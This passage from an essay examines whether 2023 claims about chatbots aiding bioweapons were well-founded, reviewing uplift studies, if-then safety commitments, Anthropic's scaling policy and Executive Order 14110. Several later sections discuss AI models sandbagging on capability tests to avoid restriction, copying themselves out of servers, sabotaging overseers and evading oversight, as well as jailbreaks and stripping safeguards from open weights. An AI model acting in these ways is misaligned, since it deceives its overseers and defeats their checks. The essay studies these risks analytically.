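That left two sources that looked like science, Sandbrink's essay and the MIT class exercise. The essay left open whether chatbots taught dangerous subjects better than a search engine did. It also mentioned the MIT exercise, as did an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety and a statement on biosecurity from the think tank Helena. When four or five documents agreed, it was often because they relied on the same one-hour exercise.

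1a3orn was harsher about the hackathon paper, which appeared while the post was in draft. The paper anticipated the objection that people could find the information elsewhere, and replied that chatbots make knowledge easier to get, which affects behaviour. 1a3orn rewrote the paper's paragraph with "Google search" in place of language models, set it in a world where search engines arrived only in 2020, and asked whether anyone would ban search because of it. If the real argument was about future models, the experiment did not support it.

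There was also a dispute about a revision. The team had given Spicy additional training on virology papers, and critics said that any dangerous knowledge therefore came from those published papers. A second version, dated 1 November, adds that this training made no appreciable difference, but shows no comparison. A co-author said on the forum that the team had been able to assess this. That may well be true, but readers have to take it on trust. The paper also doesn't explain the edit, which looks bad because the edit answers a criticism.

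1a3orn's underlying complaint was that the researchers had worked in the wrong order. They had gone from a small study to a legal proposal in the same document, when they should first have set out a full account of the risk, including the role of chatbots, and said what result would have changed their minds. None of the published studies could have shown that open models were fine.

### The authors reply

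One of the hackathon study's authors replied under the post, conceding that a comparison group using only the internet would have made the study considerably more rigorous. The team had discussed including one beforehand and decided against it. The author also agreed that nothing in the paper showed current open models to be a significant danger to the public, but still defended the claim about future models. The author argued that a chatbot is a cheap domain expert as well as a store of facts, and that people who dismiss the risk would probably not bet that chatbots will contribute nothing to drug research over the next decade.

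The same reply explains why the team ran the experiment. The author accepts that they might have made the argument without it, but says that the help chatbots can give non-experts is "often not as clear to a broader (e.g. policy) audience". This is fairly direct evidence that persuasion influenced the research. The team believed in the danger that the experiment dramatised, so the author wasn't admitting to a pretext. But the paper looked like a test rather than a demonstration built to make that danger vivid for officials.

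The argument about drug research is better than it first appears. A model that can speed up cures can probably speed up weapons too, because so much of biology serves both. 1a3orn accepted this but concluded that a tool that made every laboratory 40% faster, including a terrorist's, would be good for the world overall. That depends on whether defence keeps up with attack. Gopal and colleagues say that it doesn't in biology, where a virus can circle the globe in weeks and a vaccine takes a year or more. If they are right, a general speed-up is less reassuring in biology than it would be in office work.

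Other commenters corrected 1a3orn. The policy paper had not called for banning existing open models, and a footnote on page 31 says that it makes no claim that they are too risky. The hackathon paper proposed liability and compulsory insurance, with severe criminal penalties for developers who released weights uninsured, rather than criminalising open models themselves. 1a3orn made the post's ending more tentative and agreed that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention, but maintained two objections. The policy paper also says it is prudent to assume that the *next* generation could be dangerous enough for extreme harm, which is hard to reconcile with a footnote disclaiming predictions. And compulsory catastrophe insurance might amount to a ban, because very little open-source software would have appeared if the government had required such insurance in 1995.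 Supporters answered that safe models would be cheap to insure, but that depends on a reliable way to show that a model is safe, which nobody had in 2023.

A SecureBio employee raised the defence that is hardest to answer, which is that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, so their public papers understate their reasons. The employee admitted that someone convinced by secret evidence they have misread is still wrong, and that outsiders can't correct them. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that asks for laws based on secret evidence has to be beyond reproach in everything it does make public, and should pay people who disagree with it to examine its work. The employee liked the suggestion but noted that democracies often pass security laws based on secret intelligence. Intelligence agencies, however, answer to legislative committees that can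 see the files, and SecureBio had no equivalent.

1a3orn counted about $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy to SecureBio, $77,000 to Sandbrink and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The funding was not especially hidden, since Sandbrink and the hackathon team both acknowledge Open Philanthropy in their papers. A researcher who had spent a year and a half at another organisation it funded could recall only one project that the foundation had asked for. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind the contrary paper on weapons development.

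### Experiments with a comparison group

RAND was already running the kind of study the critics wanted. In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Small teams played attackers and spent up to seven weeks planning an attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Open Philanthropy was funding RAND too, so the result counts against the theory that the foundation was paying for alarming findings.

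The same month, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only the biologists had a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain can't be attributed to expertise alone. Still, the study was an early hint that people who already know some biology may gain the most.

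*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), a review by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, found the research immature, often speculative and frequently opaque about its methods. It concluded that current models posed no immediate biological risk on the available evidence, and that judging future ones would require better experiments. 1a3orn had said much the same thirteen months earlier, in blunter language.

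Models had improved by April 2025, when Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, several of them at SecureBio, released the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories that web searches rarely solve. Unlike SecureBio's earlier work, it included a human baseline. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The benchmark shows that a model can answer a specialist's question, but not that a beginner would know which question to ask or could carry out the answer.

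The following month, Anthropic reported a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% on the graders' scale, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. The groups were small. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model needed the stricter ASL-3 protections, and applied them as a precaution.

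These results left open whether help on paper carries over to the laboratory, which the largest trial so far tested directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work with the internet alone or with language models as well. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled a longer piece of biological work. The team registered the protocol before participants began and the statistical plan before anyone learned who had been in which group.

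In the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, which pays for biosecurity work. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The board could have found reasons to withhold a disappointing result, but it authorised publication.

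A result from the same month points the other way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to models on problems they could solve at a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with models were about four times as accurate. Most of these novices had studied some science or engineering, though not necessarily biology.

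### What 153 novices can and can't settle

The laboratory trial is the best evidence on whether chatbots help amateurs build bioweapons, and people who argue that they don't will cite it. It bears directly on the boldest claim of 2023, which concerned people with little or no laboratory training. Nearly everyone in both groups failed, even though the trial used far better models than the MIT students had and lasted weeks instead of an hour.

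Few participants finished, however. With 153 people split about evenly, 5.2% and 6.6% come to roughly four people and five. A standard 95% confidence interval around the ratio of those two rates runs from a little over a fifth to nearly three, so the trial is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by more than three quarters or almost tripling it. The researchers designed the trial to detect a clear advantage for models and didn't find one, but the result doesn't rule one out.

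The choice of participants also matters, because a trial of complete beginners shows very little about how much a chatbot would help someone with some laboratory experience. Sandbrink had set out in 2023 why beginners might gain less than the alarm suggested. Some laboratory knowledge is physical, like the muscle memory for handling instruments, and no chatbot can pass it on in text. Other knowledge is unwritten, such as the small adjustments that make a protocol work, and a good assistant might supply that. A novice lacks both kinds and gets stuck on the physical part, while someone with a year or two in a laboratory has the physical skills and gets stuck on the adjustments. The hackathon author who replied to 1a3orn made the same point from experience. As a newcomer to a synthetic biology laboratory, the author had rarely asked how to hold an instrument and had mostly asked the kind of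 question that one takes to a senior graduate student.

Most of the available evidence on trained users comes from companies assessing their own products. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders should discount these findings because Anthropic was interpreting its own tests, the same sort of evidence that 1a3orn objected to in 2023. Still, Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is unless, as some critics think, alarm helps it to sell or to shape regulation.

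Models have also changed since the summer of 2025, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices with a 2026 model. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects researchers soon to put their questions to AI agents that operate a set of specialised biological tools and explain the results in plain language. Sandbrink had flagged that combination early on. If it arrives, users will need less skill to use the specialised tools, most of which are open-source and have no safeguards. Transformer also sensibly points out that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. A typical American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources. If models chiefly help trained scientists, they reach a smaller group that has so far shown little interest in mass murder.

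A small effect could still matter a great deal. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing the weights of models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. Nearly all of those deaths come from a slightly higher chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19, which it puts at 30 million deaths. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of such a pandemic would account for 30,000, so the larger figure needs a bigger rise or a deadlier disease. It calls the estimate quite uncertain, and the result depends heavily on how many fairly competent bioterrorists exist, which nobody knows. No laboratory trial could confirm or refute such a small change in the chance of a pandemic. Both sides should worry that experiments are least able to check the part of the argument that accounts for the most deaths.

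### Which claims held up

The MIT exercise's claim about untrained people was premature, and better evidence has so far not supported it. Sandbrink's statement about what GPT-4 could already do was also premature, and he softened it himself. The hackathon's finding that safeguards on open weights can be removed cheaply was sound when published. Its forecast that later models would give more knowledgeable answers with fewer fabrications has also come true, as the virology benchmark shows. Its main conclusion, that releasing the weights of capable future models will let more people obtain dangerous viruses, remains unproven. Evidence that models improve people's performance on written tasks makes this conclusion more plausible than it was in 2023, though the laboratory trial makes it less plausible for beginners.

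Amodei's forecast to the Senate has also had mixed results. He warned that within two to three years, models could greatly widen the range of people able to mount a large attack. Two years later, the novices in Cambridge did no better with models than without them. By three years after the forecast, his own company was reporting significant help for well-resourced actors, but his warning was about people without such resources.

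None of this makes the researchers insincere. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Esvelt published a paper on preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. His group asked for DNA screening, which would do nothing about a rogue AI system, and he works for a foundation that promotes it. Judging by what he said before the campaign and where he put his effort, he fears pathogens themselves and isn't using them as a pretext for regulating AI. Gopal and colleagues describe themselves as makers of open-source software who "profoundly regret" their findings. Their published record of open projects suggests that they mean it, though it could be a pose.

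If anyone used biological weapons as a wedge, it would have to be the organisations with wider concerns that picked these papers up. The policy paper on open models gave biological weapons as one example alongside cyberattacks and mass manipulation, and it argued openly for restraint on all those grounds. Its fault was to rely on studies too weak to support its claims. One of its co-authors agreed under *Propaganda or Science* that the criticisms of the biological literature and of how strongly the paper had put its case were valid. People running a cynical campaign would presumably have been less willing to say so in public.

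### What overclaiming cost

Sincerity doesn't protect credibility and can even harm it, because people who believe a conclusion are less likely to notice that they haven't tested it. The first damage to credibility was inside the movement. When somebody linked 1a3orn's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, one commenter said that both of 1a3orn's explanations were damning for Open Philanthropy. Either it supervised its grants badly or it was deliberately producing propaganda, and in neither case would it deserve the community's support. The commenter wasn't sure this was right, but thought it should be raised.

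Outside the movement, the alarm spread more widely than the caveats. In September 2024 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists collected headlines, including a warning from Vox that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", and noted that they gave the impression that any malicious person could now get a sophisticated weapon. Specialists grew tired of such warnings. "Here we go again," writes Mauroni in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, about more articles on loners building a plague in the garage, and in his subtitle he accuses the field of loving "its own doomsaying voice". He has become a sceptic by default, which is understandable after repeated alarms but risky, since a later alarm may rest on better evidence.

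These are only a few people, and several were already sceptical. Nobody has measured how many officials trusted the advocates less because of the 2023 papers. But a legislative aide who looked up the footnotes in 2023 and found a classroom exercise would have good reason to discount later biological warnings from the same people, including the 2025 benchmark, which did have a proper comparison. If the aide had also heard that biology was a stand-in for some other fear, the weak footnotes would seem to confirm it.

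The regulatory proposals were a further reason to discount the papers. One of 1a3orn's critics defended acting on the hackathon with temporary rules while better evaluations were under way. 1a3orn answered that regulation is hardly ever temporary, and that many people in the movement wanted to lower the thresholds over time. 1a3orn would have worried much less if advocates had credibly promised to push for looser limits whenever the tests found no danger. The critic then admitted thinking that better tests would very probably confirm the danger, about two months before RAND published its result.

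## Company safety policies built on a biological example

1a3orn had wanted limits that would loosen whenever tests found no danger. Several AI companies were by then writing policies that partly met this aim. Under these policies, a company tests its new models for particular dangerous abilities and adopts expensive safeguards only if it finds one. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in 2024.

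Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and then spent about a year recommending them in private. In September 2024 he explained them to outsiders in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The paper is worth close reading for anyone looking for cases where biological risk was used as a wedge for other concerns about AI. Karnofsky had already said in public that misaligned AI might end up running the world, but most of the paper's intended readers hadn't heard him say it. He built nearly the whole paper around one chemical and biological example.

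### From tripwire to pause

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, work or release will not continue until specified safeguards are in place. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. His example is the ability to advise a malicious person, through back-and-forth conversation, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the footnotes, he describes this person as having a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and says a substantial chance might mean anything above 10%.

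To find out whether a model has got that far, Karnofsky starts with an experiment nobody could run, in which talented amateurs try to build and release a real weapon, some with the model and some without. He then proposes practical substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over Slack, to see where people get stuck and whether advice helps them continue. This would test the theory behind the worry, because if a real expert can't coach an amateur remotely, a chatbot that imitates one probably can't either. The cheapest tests ask the model chemistry and biology questions, and companies mostly relied on these in 2024.

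A model that can't answer the questions in a cheap test of this sort almost certainly can't coach a terrorist, but a good score is very weak evidence that a model can. This limitation did no harm while models scored badly, but it caused Anthropic a lot of trouble later.

If the model does have the tripwire capability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and must store it so that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the weights. Both conditions are hard to meet. Users can jailbreak models with patterns of dialogue that get around their training to refuse, and anyone who has the weights can remove that training, as the hackathon team had shown. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it. In practice this means pausing development at the first signs that a model is close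 to the capability, because a company that waits until the model has it will already possess a model it promised not to have.

Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin for growth between tests. The company planned to test its models each time effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and to set the warning threshold low enough to leave a buffer of about sixfold before models reached dangerous capabilities. A model just below the threshold at one test could then grow fourfold before the next without reaching those capabilities.

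The other two companies filled in the outline differently. OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk, including CBRN. After applying safeguards, it would release only models that scored "medium" or below and would stop developing any that scored "critical". Google DeepMind listed capabilities and safeguards but hadn't yet matched them to each other. For open-weight models, Karnofsky saw a case for promising not to publish any model that had crossed the biological tripwire, though he left open whether the benefits of open release might outweigh the risk.

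He didn't expect voluntary promises to hold when a lot of money was at stake. In his timetable, more companies and governments would publish commitments over the next year or two, followed by formal industry standards and outside audits. Lawmakers could then turn whatever had proved practical into regulation, possibly within about two years. He thought the law should end up stricter than companies' own rules. In the meantime, a company might include an escape clause that let it continue if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. METR's suggested wording would require a company that used the clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

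### What a Carnegie reader would have learned

Karnofsky is building a coalition in the ordinary way, and he openly tells the people he wants in it why the format should appeal to them despite their disagreements. Those who think dangerous models are imminent can expect real safeguards soon, while those who think such models will never arrive can expect little more than the cost of some tests. The two groups don't have to agree on whether major risks are close, which he calls a polarized topic.

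He is much less open about his own reasons for joining. The main text has a short section on other dangers, which mentions cyberattacks, persuasion, and models that complete "high-stakes and potentially dangerous tasks" on their own. AI that evades human control comes up only in a footnote quoting a 2023 executive order, and misalignment only in another quoting a research paper. An aide who read both footnotes would learn only that a government and some researchers had mentioned these dangers.

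Karnofsky concedes that companies may be preparing for the wrong risks, but writes that many threats call for similar safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, and that these would plausibly help with risks "not yet on anyone's radar". This is true, and a sensible reason to adopt general-purpose protections. The passage is particularly awkward, though, because many people, including Karnofsky, were already aware of misalignment.

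Eleven months earlier, in *We're Not Ready*, he had put the risk of "a world run by misaligned AI", or something broadly similar, between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and on roughly the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI more capable and on building more of the hardware for large training runs. The pause, or a series of pauses with small steps in between, might last decades. Since most people didn't share his views, he supported responsible scaling policies, METR and Anthropic's name for their if-then commitments. He thought these policies could win over even people who found his fears "far off, farfetched or ridiculous".

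He then wrote that the most valuable step was to agree that a pause needs preparing for at all, and that "revising pause conditions can be done from there". In other words, he wanted people to accept the principle on terms they found reasonable, and he expected to argue about wider terms later. This is the strongest support for the critics in any of these documents. 1a3orn had suspected something very similar about thresholds.

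That is half of a wedge strategy, put in writing by one of the people who designed the policies. The other half would be a recommendation to start with biology, which Karnofsky doesn't make. He mentions bioweapons only in a footnote, where he names the biology that could help people make them as the one exception, besides AI, to his usual optimism about technology, so he seems to have been sincerely worried about both. He also published this under his own name and urged fellow supporters to be equally open, in the same month that other advocates attacked such policies as dishonest. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One commenter fairly asked how far that interest explained his preference for company policies over an immediate pause, which his disclosure doesn't settle.

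Someone who read only the Carnegie paper would have known none of this, though knowing it might not have changed their decision. An official who agreed that a model able to coach a bioterrorist needs strong safeguards had agreed only to that. Without the weapons, Karnofsky's example contains no commitment, so anyone who wanted to cover misalignment would have to propose a new tripwire and defend it openly. Still, most officials would want to know that they were also helping to set up testing bodies, audits and an accepted case for pausing, all of which Karnofsky hoped would help against a larger danger.

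On 10 December, Carnegie published Karnofsky's promised follow-up on other tripwires, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024). It proposes six. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering help for amateurs and the other help for state programmes of moderate means. Two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and the last is AI that can automate AI research. Karnofsky writes that such a model could amount to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers to teams that then numbered a few hundred at most, and that the rapid progress might produce systems with dangerous goals of their own, which he calls rogue AI. He notes that such stakes have led some people to talk of extinction, though he describes the risks as "speculative and highly debatable". Before anyone crosses this tripwire, he wants a plan for preventing and detecting AI that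 seeks power against its developers' intentions.

Six days later, Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defined loss of control in the main text as the possibility of AI agents working on their own to disempower people. He then immediately returned to chemical and biological weapons for his worked example.

His criteria for a good tripwire suggest a reason for using a biological example that has little to do with winning people over. He looks for a believable route to harm, safeguards that take long preparation, and a real chance of damage in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The capability should also be testable and might arrive fairly soon. Help for amateur weapon-makers does well on all of these. Covid-19 caused trillions of dollars in damage, and the test is easy to picture. He concedes that the case for very high damages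 from cyberattacks is probably weaker, and the damage from automated AI research depends on a chain of guesses. A tripwire for evading oversight, the closest to loss of control, appears only in a list of further possibilities. Someone teaching the format by its clearest example would choose biology without meaning to disguise anything, though he would probably also notice that people responded well to it.

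Karnofsky himself identified a weakness in the plan to widen the conditions later. In the second December article, he wrote that a company can revise its policy as often as it likes, but every change to legislation means a new political battle. He therefore suggested laws that make companies publish their risk practices while leaving the details to them, or government institutes with good staff and few powers, which politicians could strengthen or weaken later. Samin had raised a similar objection, that officials who pass a narrow law about bioweapons won't want to reopen it.

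### Anthropic's levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The first version of its policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, because nobody at the company yet knew what those models would be like. ASL-3 applied, among other cases, to a model that would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that its "first area of effort" here was testing for bioweapons. That wording implies that biology was a starting point, which matches what Amodei had told the Senate two months earlier about the order in which he expected the dangers to arrive.

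Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and would push rivals to adopt similar policies. When a model reached a threshold, such as the ability to support the making of a bioweapon from start to finish, Anthropic intended to apply the safeguards itself, then take its evidence to other companies and to governments and urge them to act too. The highest levels would require protections that no company could manage alone, and Anthropic hoped that by the time models reached them the world would "clearly see the dangers".

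Anthropic counted on a biological finding to help persuade governments to act. But it expected the finding to be true, and it meant to ask for protection against the danger it had found. A wedge argument would use evidence about weapons to secure something else, and the closest Anthropic came to that was hoping the early thresholds would prepare governments for the later ones.

The policy worked inside Anthropic. To meet ASL-3, the company built classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and found them practical to run. It never had to pause, because the safeguards were ready in time. Other companies adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some added biological classifiers.

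The political half of the plan failed, and Anthropic uses biology to explain why. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, developers have released stronger models. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It could apply safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but it had no clear finding to show anyone else, and governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth.

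This weakens one of the better replies to the wedge charge, that biology came first because people could measure it. The safety policies assumed that a tripwire would give a fairly definite signal, but it didn't for biology, the danger companies had prepared for most thoroughly.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strict pairing of capabilities with safeguards is now one of its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself promised a roadmap of public goals. It will grade its own progress on them but doesn't regard them as hard commitments. It also promised Risk Reports every three to six months, which outside reviewers will examine in some circumstances.

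According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's main justification was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. Its second justification is more worrying for if-then commitments in general. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. A company that faces heavy consequences for reporting that it has crossed a threshold will tend to conclude that it hasn't.

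In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust and says the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who was by then at Anthropic, argued for the rewrite. By thezvi's account, he now considers the strategy of making specific commitments an error, and he wasn't at the company when it made them. In fairness, he had also warned Carnegie's readers about escape clauses and the limits of voluntary promises. But he had cited Anthropic's pledge to pause as a working example of the framework, and an official who took that pledge at face value will probably trust the next one less, whatever danger the company cites. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four more revisions by 8 July.

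### Which safeguards carry over

Whatever anyone's motives were, several of these safeguards now exist, and some would help against a misaligned model.

Of the safeguards built for biological risk, security for model weights carries over best to badly behaved models. It keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists and spies, and a badly behaved one away from people who would run it without precautions. Some of the same barriers would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out, since a cap on the data leaving a server applies to people and models alike. But ASL-3 was meant to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Defences against outsiders are also less effective against a model that already works inside the company, with permission to write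 code and run experiments. The biological work had not already produced a system for monitoring such models by 2026, when Anthropic's new roadmap still listed as a goal keeping central records of its critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

Methods of testing for biological misuse carry over in part to other AI risks. Companies had to learn to test on a schedule, draw out a model's best performance, leave a margin for error and let outsiders attack their safeguards. These practices also help show whether a model can automate AI research or break out of a server, but they measure only ability. Testers who try hard to get a model to do something and fail usually conclude that it can't. That inference is reasonable for a tool but much weaker for a system with aims of its own, which might have a reason to do badly, particularly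 if a good score would lead people to restrict it. Biology tests don't reveal what a model would do when it thought nobody was checking.

Disclosure extends fairly easily from biological risks to other risks. Anthropic found its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards useful enough to make such reports a regular duty. A report that explains how a model's abilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards fit together can cover misalignment as well as pathogens, and an independent reviewer who sees the unredacted text can challenge the analysis of either. Readers will still learn only what the company knows, and companies don't know very much about a model's aims.

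The classifiers hardly transfer to other risks. They detect text about weapons, and a model could quietly sabotage its overseers' work without mentioning any. They are also the first achievement Anthropic lists for the policy.

None of this work produced a reliable way to tell whether a model's aims are safe. Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that the science of detecting and controlling misaligned power-seeking was young, and that it wasn't clear how or when anyone would be able to do it reliably. Anthropic's 2026 roadmap includes measures to ensure that Claude follows its constitution, the company's written account of how the model should think and act, but that research is separate and draws little on ASL-3. If anyone did intend the focus on biology as a way to get protection from misalignment, they mostly got security measures and documentation.

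David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* helps to explain the gap. It objects to treating AI as the same sort of danger as a pathogen, and sets aside the risk of AI helping people to make pathogens. Manheim says the comparison has directly inspired policies, and Anthropic's levels are an obvious candidate. Pathogens attack bodies, which hardly change, have evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could also do harm through computers, markets, courts and power grids, few of which were built to withstand attack. Laboratory workers also have a selfish reason to follow biosafety rules, because they would be among the first to fall ill, whereas an AI developer who skips a test runs no comparable personal risk.

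One commenter protested that immunologists barely understand their own field. Manheim answered that they at least have accepted, if expensive, ways to find answers, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. This is the difference that matters most for the company policies. A biosafety level works because the laboratory knows roughly what its organism does, and the organism doesn't behave better when it is observed. Anthropic partly acknowledged the problem in 2023, when it warned that its own safety levels would need rapid correction, unlike biosafety levels.

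The case for shared safeguards survives most of this criticism. Manheim allows that similar strategies can sometimes work in both fields once people understand the limits. Another commenter pointed out that an analogy is good or bad only for a particular purpose. Pathogens are a good model for persuading a company to lock up dangerous things, test them before release and report accidents, but a bad one for judging when an AI system is safe to release.

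A third commenter defended the comparison as the fastest way to explain the idea to a complete amateur. Manheim replied that people who address the public should give up shortcuts that imply false things. He would accept the claim that Covid-19 taught us to intervene early against exponential growth, but not the claim that "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". His worry also applies to officials, because an official who learned about AI safety mainly from the biological example will tend to imagine AI as something dangerous in a container that outsiders might steal.

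## The Biden executive order and the renamed safety institutes

The American government's first attempt to oversee advanced models was no more durable than Anthropic's safety policy, which the company could rewrite because no outsider had a say in it. On 30 October 2023, the month after Anthropic published that policy, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to give the government the test results for their most powerful models. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and any later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did less than fifteen months later.

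*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, few of which concern biology. Biden opened with fraud, discrimination, disinformation and harm to workers as well as national security. He assigned agencies work on privacy, civil rights, visas for AI specialists and labels for computer-generated images. The administration openly took on so many problems that it hardly needed one frightening example to justify the rest. But the provisions safety advocates cared about were those on the most capable models, and weapons come first in several of them.

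### What developers had to report

The order's main term was "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, have a wide range of uses and contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. A model with these abilities counted even if it had safeguards, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer dangerous requests.

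The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

So the order's definition, published in the government's official journal, listed loss of control beside weapons and cyberattacks. Karnofsky later quoted the order in a footnote to his Carnegie paper. Anyone who supported the order because of bioweapons could have learned about the larger fear by reading the definition. But most people don't read definitions, and Vice President Harris's phrase "AI-formulated bioweapons" is easier to remember than a sub-clause about obfuscation. The purpose wasn't hidden, though critics can reasonably complain about the emphasis.

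The reporting duty drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four subjects:

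- help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons
- the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself

Only one of these is biological. Without its references to biology, the measure would still have required companies to report on self-replication, so it covered more than the danger officials talked about most. It was also much milder than the licences that Bengio and Wasil wanted, because the reporting clause gave the government information but no power to stop a release.

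Nobody could say in advance which models had these abilities, so the order used training computation as a stand-in until the Commerce Department defined something better. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in about seventeen minutes.

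The lower threshold is hard to explain if biology was only a pretext. A specialised model of genomes is unlikely to deceive its overseers. Many such models would fall outside the order's own definition because their training data is narrow and they have too few parameters, but the drafters covered them anyway. Someone who mainly wanted power over general-purpose chatbots would have gained nothing by including them and would have risked annoying biologists and drug companies.

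Some of the order's provisions resemble what Amodei and Bengio had proposed to the Senate in July, and Politico had just described donor-funded advisers working in several departments. But the order's text doesn't show who wanted each provision, and a resemblance doesn't show which argument persuaded the drafters.

### Are AI models the right place to stop an attack?

Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, objected in early 2024 that AI is "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain" at which to prevent biological attacks. An attacker also needs specialised equipment, practical skill and extensive experimentation. Ball's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It was a breakthrough, but scientists still need experiments to learn how a protein behaves among the millions of others in a cell. He argues that people with the laboratory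 and training to do that probably don't need AI to build a weapon.

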